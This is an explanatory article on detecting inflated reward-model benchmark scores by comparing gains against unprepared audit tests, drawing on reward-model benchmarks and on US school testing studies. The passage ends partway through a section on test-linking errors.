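# Detecting Inflated Reward Model Scores with Low-Stakes Audit Tests

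## Reward models, their benchmarks and what score inflation means

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Most reward models are language models with an altered final layer. Developers use them to train chatbots and other language models because this training needs far more ratings than people could supply. Many reward models are free to download, and developers choosing one usually look first at public benchmarks, which are tests whose results appear on leaderboards and in launch announcements.

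A reward model's benchmark score may rise because the model has become better at telling good answers from bad ones, or because its makers have fitted it to the benchmark, knowingly or not. Education researchers faced the same problem with US school tests and checked score gains against a second test that nobody had prepared for. One can run a similar check on reward models.

### From comparisons to a score

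Training starts from pairs of answers. A person, or sometimes another language model, looks at two answers to one prompt and marks the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe: copy an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy on many such pairs. The link between numbers and preferences is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

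$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Say A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. Then e² is 7.39, e¹ is 2.72, and the formula gives a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%, that the rater chooses A. The training penalty for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the average penalty.

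Only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a reward of 4.5 from one model can't be compared with a reward of 4.5 from another. Benchmarks therefore count how often a reward model puts two answers in the right order. "Score inflation" refers to that benchmark result, not to the rewards.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example in which the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three short descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a third that kept the error and added a clause of padding scored 4.66. With these scores, the formula gives the correct description a 50% chance of being preferred to the short wrong one and a 46% chance of being preferred to the long one.

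Errors like this matter because developers use the scores to train language models and to choose between their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A language model trained on the rewards above would learn to pad its answers. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data as a use.

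The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they output a single number for a whole answer. They usually compute it from the model's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Miao, Liang and Du (2026) point out in *AdaJudge* that this works well for detecting a wrong final conclusion but less well for detecting a flaw in the middle of an answer. Averaging over all tokens has a different weakness, since a long answer dilutes the signal.

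The alternative is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgment before it gives a verdict. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one 8-billion-parameter model to give verdicts either immediately or after written reasoning. With immediate verdicts, which are close to scalar scoring, it got 87.5% on RewardBench and 65.1% on JudgeBench, two benchmarks described below. With written reasoning first, it got 91.9% and 72.4%. Written reasoning takes more computation, however. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* contrasts the single token a scalar model uses with the at least thousands of tokens OpenAI's o3-mini-high needed for each JudgeBench sample. RLHF involves scoring a very large number of answers, so scalar models remain attractive even where they are less accurate.

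### Three benchmarks

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%.

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Its 2,985 pairs cover ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety (including when to refuse) and reasoning (mostly code and mathematics). The overall score is now an equally weighted average of the four sections.

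RM-Bench tests whether reward models can tell right answers from wrong ones when style varies. Liu and colleagues produced a right and a wrong answer to each prompt in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. "Normal" accuracy compares answers in the same style, "easy" accuracy covers pairs where the right answer is longer or more formatted, and "hard" accuracy covers pairs where the wrong answer is. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy pairs and 46.6% on hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing.

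*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains only pairs with one objectively right and one objectively wrong answer. Its 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and come from difficult questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The five reward models tested scored between 59% and 64%. Scoring is stricter for language models acting as judges, which see each pair in both orders and are marked wrong if their verdicts contradict each other. A judge that guessed at random each time would get 25%, so judges' scores are not directly comparable with those of scalar reward models.

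### How much room RewardBench has left

RewardBench leaves very little room for higher scores. The highest score in the 2024 paper was 89.0, for a model called ArmoRM, but that average included a fifth section of older and noisier test sets at half weight. ArmoRM averages 90.8 on the four main sections alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier open model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, at 95.1. Models no longer need special training to get close. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports 89.7 for DS-V4-Flash, a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

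A reward model with perfect judgment would score below 100 on RewardBench, because some of the official answers are wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used responses from 114 models to look for questions on which stronger models disagree with the official answer more often than weaker ones do. They flagged 86 of the 2,652 RewardBench questions they examined. That is 3% of the questions, but the flags affect about 5% of the overall score, because 67 of them fall in the two chat sections, which are small but count for half the score. A review by a strong language model found that 81% of flagged questions across the study's seven benchmarks were mislabeled or subjective, as were 3% of unflagged ones. A reward model with perfect judgment would therefore probably score around 95, and a model that scored well above that would have to be agreeing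 with some wrong labels.

RewardBench still separates the first model from the fifth, but it can hardly measure further progress. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a saturation index, due to Akhtar and colleagues, that compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its statistical error. For the five best earlier scalar models in the Skywork comparison, which score from 95.1 down to 93.1, the index is 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the band labeled "high". However, the index uses a larger error than usual because it treats 2,985 questions as if they were about 55. With an ordinary standard error, the 2-point gap is more than three times what chance would typically produce.

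### Stakes, targets and inflation

High-stakes school tests change how hard pupils and teachers work. A reward model's weights are fixed, so it gives the same prompt and answer essentially the same score whether or not anyone publishes the result. The pressure acts earlier, on the people who build the model. They choose the training data, the settings and which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at some point in training) to release, and a good benchmark result brings them users and attention. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) introduces several of the reward models it studies by their leaderboard place at release. Malik and colleagues write openly of benchmarks as something for developers to "hillclimb", meaning to improve against step by step.

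Choosing the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score inflates the reported score, even when all the checkpoints are equally good. Suppose a developer has 20 candidates, each of which would get 65% on an unlimited set of JudgeBench-style questions. On 350 pairs, chance moves each score by about 2.5 points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score almost 5 points too high on average. With 20 candidates at 90% on RewardBench, the same selection adds only about 1 point, because RewardBench is larger. Real checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still bias the score upward.

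The target is the ability a score is meant to measure, such as judging which answer is better across real use. Score inflation is a rise in a test score larger than the improvement in the target warrants. It does not imply cheating. Developers may focus on the parts of the target that the benchmark covers and neglect the rest (reallocation). The model may learn details of the test that are unrelated to the target, such as the better answer tending to be longer (coaching). Test questions, or close copies, may also end up in the training data (contamination), as happened when RewardBench prompts leaked into a Skywork training set. Tan and colleagues also suspect contamination in RewardBench's reasoning section, where the best model reached 97%, because the section's mathematics data is now common in reward model training.

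Whether a reward model's score is inflated depends on what the score is meant to measure. When Miao and colleagues added their new scoring method to a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, its RM-Bench average rose from 58.0 to 59.8. Normal accuracy rose from 60.2 to 66.0, but hard accuracy fell from 34.7 to 21.1. This is an improvement for a developer whose answers all share one style, but a setback for anyone who wants the correct answer to score higher regardless of style.

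### The audit test and the transfer ratio

An audit test is a second test of the same ability that nobody prepares for and whose score brings no reward. The transfer ratio compares the two gains:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{gain on the audit test}}{\text{gain on the public benchmark}}$$

If a new reward model raises the benchmark score from 85 to 93 and the audit score from 70 to 74, the ratio of audit gain to benchmark gain is 4 / 8, or 0.5. The real scores here come from the Skywork comparison and are less clear-cut. RM-Bench and JudgeBench stand in for audit tests only to show the arithmetic, since both are public and developers can tune for them too.

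| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4 | 69.2 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 75.4 | 70.2 |

INF-ORM outscores ArmoRM by 4.7 points on RewardBench, 6.2 on RM-Bench and 10.5 on JudgeBench, so its gains on RM-Bench and JudgeBench are 1.3 and 2.2 times its RewardBench gain. When the Skywork model is compared with ArmoRM, the same ratio is 1.2 for JudgeBench and −1.7 for RM-Bench, where the score moved in the opposite direction from RewardBench. Across 31 leading open reward models, the Skywork team found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 was accompanied by better, worse or unchanged results on other benchmarks.

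### Three explanations for a missing gain

It is tempting to read a ratio of 0.5 as "half the gain was fake". That would be right only under generous assumptions. Let g be the real improvement in the target, and let a and b be how strongly the benchmark and the audit test respond to it. Then

$$\text{benchmark gain} = a\,g + \text{inflation} + \text{chance}$$

$$\text{audit gain} = b\,g + \text{chance}$$

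In the earlier example of gains of 8 and 4 points, 4 of the 8 points are inflation if both tests respond equally and chance plays no part. But the same gains could occur without inflation if the audit test is half as sensitive to the kind of improvement made. They could also occur if the true gain was 6 points on both tests and chance raised one measured gain by 2 points and lowered the other by 2. The ratio alone cannot distinguish these cases, so an audit needs further evidence.

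If competition on a benchmark inflates scores, the gap between benchmark and audit scores should appear after developers start competing on the benchmark, be wider for models tuned on it, and be widest on questions that most resemble the published ones. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) warn of a related problem in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. When a language model is trained on rewards, its better benchmark results may come from quirks of the training pipeline rather than better reasoning.

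If the tests measure different things, the same change to a model should move their scores by different amounts, even when nobody tuned for either. The two-way model from Wu and colleagues is a useful comparison because switching on written reasoning changes how it judges but not its training data. This added 4.4 points on RewardBench, 7.9 on RM-Bench and 7.3 on JudgeBench, the last two both more than one and a half times the RewardBench gain. Part of the reason is probably that RewardBench scores are already near the maximum, which limits gains there and raises transfer ratios. A ratio above 1 on a benchmark with so little room left is therefore weak evidence that nothing was inflated.

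It is easy to underrate noise as an explanation. With 350 pairs and accuracy near 62%, a JudgeBench score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 3.7 points if their errors are unrelated. The five reward models in the original JudgeBench paper differed by at most 4.9 points. Scoring every model on the same pairs makes comparisons more precise, because models tend to get the same questions wrong, but few published tables give the pair-by-pair results needed to calculate how much more precise.

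Published scores for the same model also differ. The table above puts Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 at 64.7 on RM-Bench, while Wu and colleagues list it at 72.1. With their figures, the transfer ratio from ArmoRM changes from −1.7, meaning the gain reversed, to 1.0, meaning it carried over in full. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprints the breakdown behind the lower score: 70.5 on easy pairs, 74.2 on normal and 49.3 on hard. An easy score below the normal one is odd for a model with this much style bias. An easy score of 92.8 would bring the average to exactly 72.1, so one wrong entry may explain the whole difference.

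## US school test gains checked against a second test

American researchers began checking gains on high-stakes school tests against second tests around 1990. In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, had reported that pupils in every state scored above the national average on commercial elementary school tests. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Outdated norms could explain part of the effect, because publishers compared current pupils with a sample tested years earlier. Measuring how much pupils had really learned required a test that their teachers had not prepared them for.

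### A district retakes its old test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, checked third-graders' test gains against a second test in a large, poor urban district they had promised not to name. The district published each school's median score, and people there saw the test as high-stakes. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", until 1986, and a similar one, "Test B", from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

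The scores are in grade equivalents, which count school years and tenths of a year, each tenth being roughly a month of schooling. An average third-grader tested in spring scores 3.7. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986 and 3.7 on the unfamiliar Test B in 1987. By 1990 the median on Test B had risen to 4.3, so the district seemed to have recovered, but the median on Test C that year was only 3.83, about four months below the 1986 result.

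A gain of 0.6 on Test B and a loss of 0.42 on Test C give a transfer ratio of −0.7. The loss doesn't mean pupils had become worse at mathematics, because teachers had been preparing pupils for Test C in 1986 and the starting score was probably inflated too. Comparing the two tests in the same year is safer. About 750 pupils took both in 1990. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and, after an adjustment for Test C's older norms, at the 51st on Test C.

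In reading, the median school's Test B score rose by only one month between 1987 and 1990. Because there was so little gain to inflate, the median pupil did equally well on both tests in grade equivalents. But the researchers found gaps of three months in reading and seven in mathematics on another test, which they wrote themselves. It matched Test B in content but included open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. Such questions may be harder for anyone, so the researchers calibrated the test against Test B in two other districts, one where testing was low-stakes and one that had high-stakes testing but did not use Test B.

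Pupils may not try on a test that doesn't count, which could explain their lower scores. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with the same format and content but new questions. This form didn't count either, yet the median pupil scored 4.8 on it in mathematics, against 4.9 on the district's own test, and 4.1 against 4.2 in reading. Having recently taken Test B may have helped these pupils and hidden some loss of effort. Still, low effort seems unlikely to explain a seven-month gap on the other tests when it made so little difference here. If the inflation had come mainly from drilling pupils on the actual questions, scores should have dropped when the questions changed. They barely did, so what pupils had learned was probably tied to Test B's format and choice of content.

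### Kentucky and Texas against the national test

Later studies mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by samples of pupils, with no consequences for them or their teachers. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the whole test can cover far more material than one pupil could finish. Researchers compare gains on NAEP and state tests in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

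Kentucky tried to make its high-stakes state test, KIRIS, worth teaching to by emphasizing writing, hands-on tasks and open-ended questions. The state rewarded schools that improved. Where scores stayed flat or fell, it sent in a "distinguished educator" and put the entire staff on probation (Education Week, 1998). Scores rose quickly. The fourth-grade index, which runs from 0 to 140, went from 26.4 to 33.2 in one year, according to Education Week's *The Comeback State* (1994).

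*The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared gains on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, with changes in the state's NAEP scores. Fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, while NAEP scores did not rise. Mathematics scores on NAEP rose between 1992 and 1996, but only about a quarter as much as on KIRIS.

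*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains in their own schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Koretz argued in an interview with Education Week (2008) that even a test of exactly the right material can produce inflated scores if teachers neglect other material that matters. Teachers only need to be able to predict something about next year's test, such as its content, format or scoring.

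But Kentucky's NAEP scores did rise later. Education Week (1999) reported that the state's fourth-graders went from about 2 points below the national average in reading in 1992 to 4 points above it in 1998. Kentucky had left some pupils with disabilities out of the 1998 test, which cast doubt on the gain. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, described a follow-up that compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's reading test. It concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. An audit would have shown an improvement after six years but not after two. Perhaps pupils get used to a test faster than they improve at reading, in which case an early transfer ratio will underestimate long-run transfer.

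In Texas, pupils had to pass the state's TAAS test to graduate from high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Scores rose so much that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found much smaller gains on the national NAEP test. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP, a transfer ratio of 0.42. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the TAAS, up to 0.49, but as a combined group they gained only 0.15 on NAEP.

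The ratio of 0.42 is still too favorable to the Texas program, because white fourth-graders nationwide gained about 0.05 on NAEP over the same years, and Texas pupils would presumably have made a similar gain without the TAAS. Subtracting 0.05 from both gains leaves 0.08 on NAEP and 0.26 on the TAAS, a ratio of 0.31. However, Klein and colleagues overstate the gap slightly when they describe the TAAS gains as several times larger than the NAEP gains in every comparison. For white pupils' reading, the TAAS gain was 2.4 times as large.

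The gap between black and white pupils also differed between the two tests. On NAEP it was one standard deviation in fourth-grade reading in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On the TAAS it had shrunk to about half that. Part of the shrinkage may have come from pupils reaching the top of the scale, since white pupils were more likely to be there already. But a ceiling also holds down overall gains on the TAAS, so without it they would have exceeded the NAEP gains by even more.

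Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, but this part of their evidence is weak. They found almost no relation between a school's TAAS scores and its scores on the other tests. They also found that schools with more poor pupils did no worse in TAAS mathematics (the correlation between poverty and scores was 0.13). Toenjes (2005), in *What Do Klein et al. Tell Us About Test Scores in Texas?*, calculated the same correlation for 2,825 Texas schools and got −0.55, close to what one would expect. The 20 schools were clearly unusual, so it seems best to set them aside. The NAEP comparison does not depend on them.

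### Chicago's gains, question by question

Starting in 1996–97, Chicago held back pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 who scored too low in reading or mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills (ITBS), a commercial multiple-choice test. It also put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* reports that 71 elementary schools were on probation in the first year and that their staff were extremely worried about their jobs.

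Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago with other Midwestern cities that had no such policy. Chicago's ITBS scores rose relative to theirs by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. Chicago's pupils also took a state test, the IGAP, which the city did not use to decide promotion or probation. Their IGAP scores kept rising, but they had been rising before the policy too. After allowing for the earlier trend, Jacob estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect on IGAP scores, so the transfer ratio was about zero. The ratio of the raw gains would have been positive because it would have included the earlier trend.

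The IGAP was an imperfect audit test. Before 1995 it was the test Chicago's schools worried about, because newspapers compared schools by their IGAP results. If teachers then moved their preparation to the ITBS, pupils would have become less familiar with the IGAP, and their IGAP scores could have hidden real learning.

The table gives the gains in standard deviations. The Chicago figures are relative to other cities or to earlier trends, and the others are simple changes over time.

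| Case | High-stakes gain | Gain on other test | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading, 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Kentucky, grade 4 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Kentucky, grade 8 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, white pupils, 1994–98 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Chicago, mathematics | 0.35 | slightly below 0 | about 0 |
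| Chicago, reading | 0.25 | slightly below 0 | about 0 |

Chicago used the same form of the ITBS in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could see how pupils' answers to identical questions changed. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on complex skills, such as solving word problems and interpreting data. Computation is easier to drill and makes up more of the ITBS than of the IGAP. This looks like reallocation, with teachers spending more time on what the ITBS covered most.

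Reading gains showed no such pattern by type of question, but they were larger later in the test, rising from 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions to 6.7 points on the last fifth. The most likely explanation is that pupils who used to give up before the end now kept going. Jacob calculated that increased guessing could explain at most 10 to 15% of the ITBS gains.

### Why a steady lack of effort matters less for trends

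The effort objection applies to NAEP as well, since pupils have no outside reason to do well on it. It matters less there because these studies compare gains over time, an argument Klein and colleagues make for NAEP in Texas. If pupils could score 60 on an audit test one year and 64 four years later, but lose 5 points each time because they don't try, they score 55 and then 59. Both scores are too low, but the gain of 4 points is correct. Low effort would reduce the measured gain to 1 point only if the loss grew from 5 points to 8.

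The argument assumes that low effort lowers scores by a fixed number of points, but it might instead lower them by a fixed share. If pupils always leave the last fifth of a test blank, they also lose about a fifth of any gain, so a ratio that should be 1 comes out at 0.8. This bias is far too small to explain ratios of 0.25 in Kentucky or zero in Chicago.

Changing effort is more of a problem, and the clearest examples come from high-stakes tests. Twelfth-graders in Kentucky made large gains on the state test in 1994, and an official told Education Week (1994) that these came partly from "a big change in motivation". The Chicago reading scores suggest the same thing. A pupil who works to the last page gets a higher score without reading any better, so extra effort on the high-stakes test is itself a source of inflation and not only a flaw in the audit.

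Effort is not a problem with reward models, so an audit of one can compare levels as well as trends.

### What the Texas questions show about content

A more serious objection is that the two tests cover different things. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, accept that even meaningful gains on a state test will usually carry over only partly to NAEP, because the two tests support different conclusions about pupils. They consider comparing trends useful only when the disparity is very large.

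A gap can arise just because the two tests weight content differently. Suppose computation makes up 60% of a state test and 20% of a national one, with problem-solving making up the rest. Pupils improve by 10 points on computation and 2 on problem-solving. The state score rises by 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points, and the national score by 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. The transfer ratio is 3.6 / 6.8 = 0.53, even though the whole state gain reflects real learning.

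Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, examined how much such differences matter and found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which presents a statistical model of such trends, reports that gains on state tests across four states in the 1990s exceeded NAEP gains by an average of 0.08 standard deviations every two years. The Texas reading figures are similar, with white fourth-graders gaining 0.18 more on the TAAS than on NAEP over four years, or 0.09 every two years. The transfer ratio also depends on the size of the state gain. With an excess of 0.08, half the gain carried over if the state test rose by 0.16, but only a fifth did if it rose by 0.10.

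Jacob then used data on individual TAAS and NAEP questions to find out why the gains in Texas diverged. NAEP has questions that pupils answer in their own words, and many of its multiple-choice questions allow or require calculators or rulers, but these differences did not explain the larger gains on the TAAS. Differences in the skills tested and the format of the questions explained the larger gains in fourth grade but not in eighth.

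For fourth grade, the content objection explains the gap, but it doesn't settle whether the gains were inflated. Texas wrote new questions each year, but Klein and colleagues note that the new ones closely resembled the old in type, wording and graphics, and that some schools hired outside contractors to help raise TAAS scores. If teachers concentrated on the skills and formats they expected on the TAAS, pupils would improve most on questions that used them. Readers can take the gain at face value as a measure of whether pupils have mastered the TAAS material, but not as a measure of their mathematics in general.

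The eighth-grade result is harder to explain by differences in test content. Jacob's categories may have been too broad to pick up narrow coaching, or something other than teaching may have raised the TAAS scores. The content objection is also weak for the 1991 district, because the audit test in mathematics was the district's former test and the researchers wrote their test to match the content of Test B.

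### Phelps's case against lax security

*The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) argues that lax test security causes score inflation, whatever the stakes. Phelps grants that score inflation is real and common (*Dan Koretz's Big Con*, Nonpartisan Education Review). Phelps relies mainly on Cannell's data. By Phelps's count, all but one of the tests Cannell studied carried no legal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Districts bought these tests and ran them themselves. Staff could look at the questions beforehand, reuse the same form every year, allow extra time and do the scoring. States that traditionally performed poorly had more inflation on these tests, whether or not they also had a high-stakes test.

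This is a good argument against using the Lake Wobegon effect as proof that sanctions inflate scores. But part of the dispute is about the word "stakes". Phelps counts only consequences set by law or regulation, such as a pupil being denied a diploma, while earlier researchers also counted newspaper coverage. Phelps agrees that district and school administrators wanted rising scores to advertise, and that some people cheated. So Cannell's data suggest that publicity is enough to inflate scores when security is poor. Developers of reward models are in a similar position, since no law penalizes a low RewardBench score but a high one attracts users. RewardBench also has almost no security, because anyone can download the questions.

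Lax security explains the other studies less well. Phelps objects that the 1991 study relied on an unidentified district and unidentified tests, and outsiders indeed cannot check it. But pupils did about equally well on the parallel form, and they should have done worse if leaked questions or altered answer sheets had raised the district's scores. Chicago reused the same ITBS questions, so teachers could have remembered them. Cheating could also explain some of the gains at the end of the reading test, if teachers allowed extra time or filled in blanks. But it is a less natural explanation for the mathematics gains, which were more than twice as large on basic skills as on complex ones.

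Cheating may have mattered more in Texas, where teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils and there were documented cases, but no one has shown how much of the gap it explains. Phelps also has a point about coaching, since Nonpartisan Education Review cites experiments that find only modest effects. These could still add up when a whole school system prepares for the same test for years. The two explanations are compatible, because high stakes give people a reason both to coach and to cheat, and poor security makes cheating easier. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, list cheating alongside coaching and reallocation among the unintended consequences of test-based accountability.

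### Gains that did carry over

Some gains appeared on tests that nobody had prepared for. Even in Texas, fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations in NAEP mathematics from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than fourth-graders nationwide. TAAS gains were larger but cover 1994 to 1998, so a ratio of the two would be unreliable. Some of the NAEP improvement may also have come before the TAAS program, which Texas didn't fully introduce until 1994.

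In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2009) looked for real gains from the federal law that made every state test its pupils annually and hold schools accountable. They used states that already had such systems, where the law changed less, as a comparison group and checked whether NAEP scores rose faster in the other states after the law took effect. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, with some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, but they found no gain in reading.

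Dee and Jacob cite a different reading of the NAEP record by Bruce Fuller and colleagues, who concluded that fourth-graders' progress had slowed since the law. Fuller's team looked at the historical trend, which mixes the effect of the law with everything else that changed, so the comparison between states is better evidence about the law. Its result also agrees with an earlier study by Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb, who found that NAEP mathematics scores grew more between 1996 and 2000 in states with stronger accountability. Neither study gives a transfer ratio, because neither compares the NAEP gain with the gain on the state tests. High-stakes testing can improve students' mathematics and still inflate the scores that states publish.

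Experiments that assign rewards at random give firmer evidence about cause, and two of them had different results. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports on a program in Kenya that offered teachers in 50 of 100 primary schools prizes based on district exams. By the second year, pupils in those schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher than pupils in the other schools on the exams that determined the prizes, but no higher on other exams. Teachers did not attend more often or assign more homework, but they held more test preparation sessions. The gains faded after the prizes ended.

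Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found much broader gains in rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers there received bonuses based on their pupils' improvement in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which earned no bonus. These results show that teachers had not raised the rewarded scores by sacrificing the other two subjects, though the science and social studies tests are not audit tests of mathematics or language.

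The tests may partly explain the difference. The Indian test mixed routine questions with ones that asked pupils to apply an idea in an unfamiliar form, so practicing a fixed set of formats would have been a poor way to earn a bonus. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both kinds of question. The Kenyan exams were more predictable, and Koretz considers predictability necessary for inflation. The two programs also differed in country, payment rules and much else, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from test design.

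## How well state test gains predicted national test gains, 2009 to 2024

The transfer ratios from Kentucky, Texas and Chicago describe only three places, and chance affects each of them. Hundreds of comparisons make it possible to estimate the size of the chance errors and how much NAEP gains usually rise with state gains. *Two Watches*, by reardon and colleagues, does this for changes in state test and NAEP scores over two-year periods between 2009 and 2024. The figures below come from the August revision unless a sentence mentions the first version, from May 2026.

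### 628 pairs of changes

The study covers reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 in all 50 states and Washington, DC. That makes 204 combinations of state, subject and grade, so six two-year periods give 1,224 possible pairs of changes. The study leaves out 2019 to 2022, when the pandemic caused unusually large changes. Changes are in standard deviations of pupils' scores in the first year of each period.

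A pair is usable only if the state kept the same test and the same pass marks for both years and published enough detail. This left 628 pairs, 327 of them from 2015 onward. For 2013 to 2015, when many states were replacing their tests, only 26 of 204 were usable. The results therefore describe states that kept their tests unchanged, where teachers also have the most chance to learn what to expect.

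If a state changed its test and nobody noticed, the change could look like inflation. The researchers therefore rechecked the state documents for every pair in which the two tests differed by more than 0.15. They mixed in pairs that differed by less than 0.05 and reviewed them all without knowing which were which. They found a few test changes that the first search had missed, all in pairs that differed by more than 0.15.

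### From measured changes to true ones

The model assumes that each state has a true change on each test, meaning the change one would find without any chance error. What researchers observe is

$$\text{measured change} = \text{true change} + \text{error}$$

For NAEP, the error comes mainly from sampling. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state, subject and grade. If pupils were picked one by one at random, a two-year change would have an error of about 0.034. The actual error is about 0.047, because the pupils come from around 100 schools, and pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores. State tests cover nearly all pupils, so they have almost no sampling error.

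Measured NAEP changes vary from state to state partly because the true changes vary and partly because of sampling error. NAEP publishes the size of its sampling error, so the model can subtract that part of the variance. For the periods since 2015, the true changes have a variance of 0.00164, so they typically differ from the average by about 0.040 (the standard deviation), which is less than the error of 0.047.

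Reliability is the share of measured variance that is real. For NAEP changes it is 0.45 since 2015 and 0.48 since 2009, so more than half of the variation in the audit results is noise. An error of 0.047 is small compared with the 0.79 difference between Kentucky's early reading gains on the two tests, but it is larger than the recent trend in state test scores, which have risen by an average of only 0.029 every two years since 2015.

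Over the same periods, NAEP scores fell by an average of 0.018. The gap between the two tests is 0.047, or 0.051 counting from 2009. When reardon and colleagues call this gap bias, they mean only that state trends are biased as estimates of NAEP trends. Dividing the average NAEP change by the average state change would give a transfer ratio of −0.6, but this is not very informative because ratios are unstable when gains are close to zero.

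The model also estimates whether states with larger true gains on their own tests have larger true gains on NAEP. It does so through the covariance, which is positive when the two changes tend to be above average together. Since 2015 the covariance has been 0.00210 and the variance of the state test changes 0.00789, which gives a correlation of

$$r = \frac{0.00210}{\sqrt{0.00164 \times 0.00789}} = 0.58$$

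For the whole period since 2009 it is 0.45.

### Errors in linking one year's test to the next

These correlations are probably too low, because they were calculated as if state tests had almost no error. States change the questions each year but repeat some from earlier tests to put the results on the old scale. If pupils have improved unusually fast on the repeated questions, the state's score rises too much. Testing every pupil doesn't reduce this linking error, because it comes from the choice of questions.

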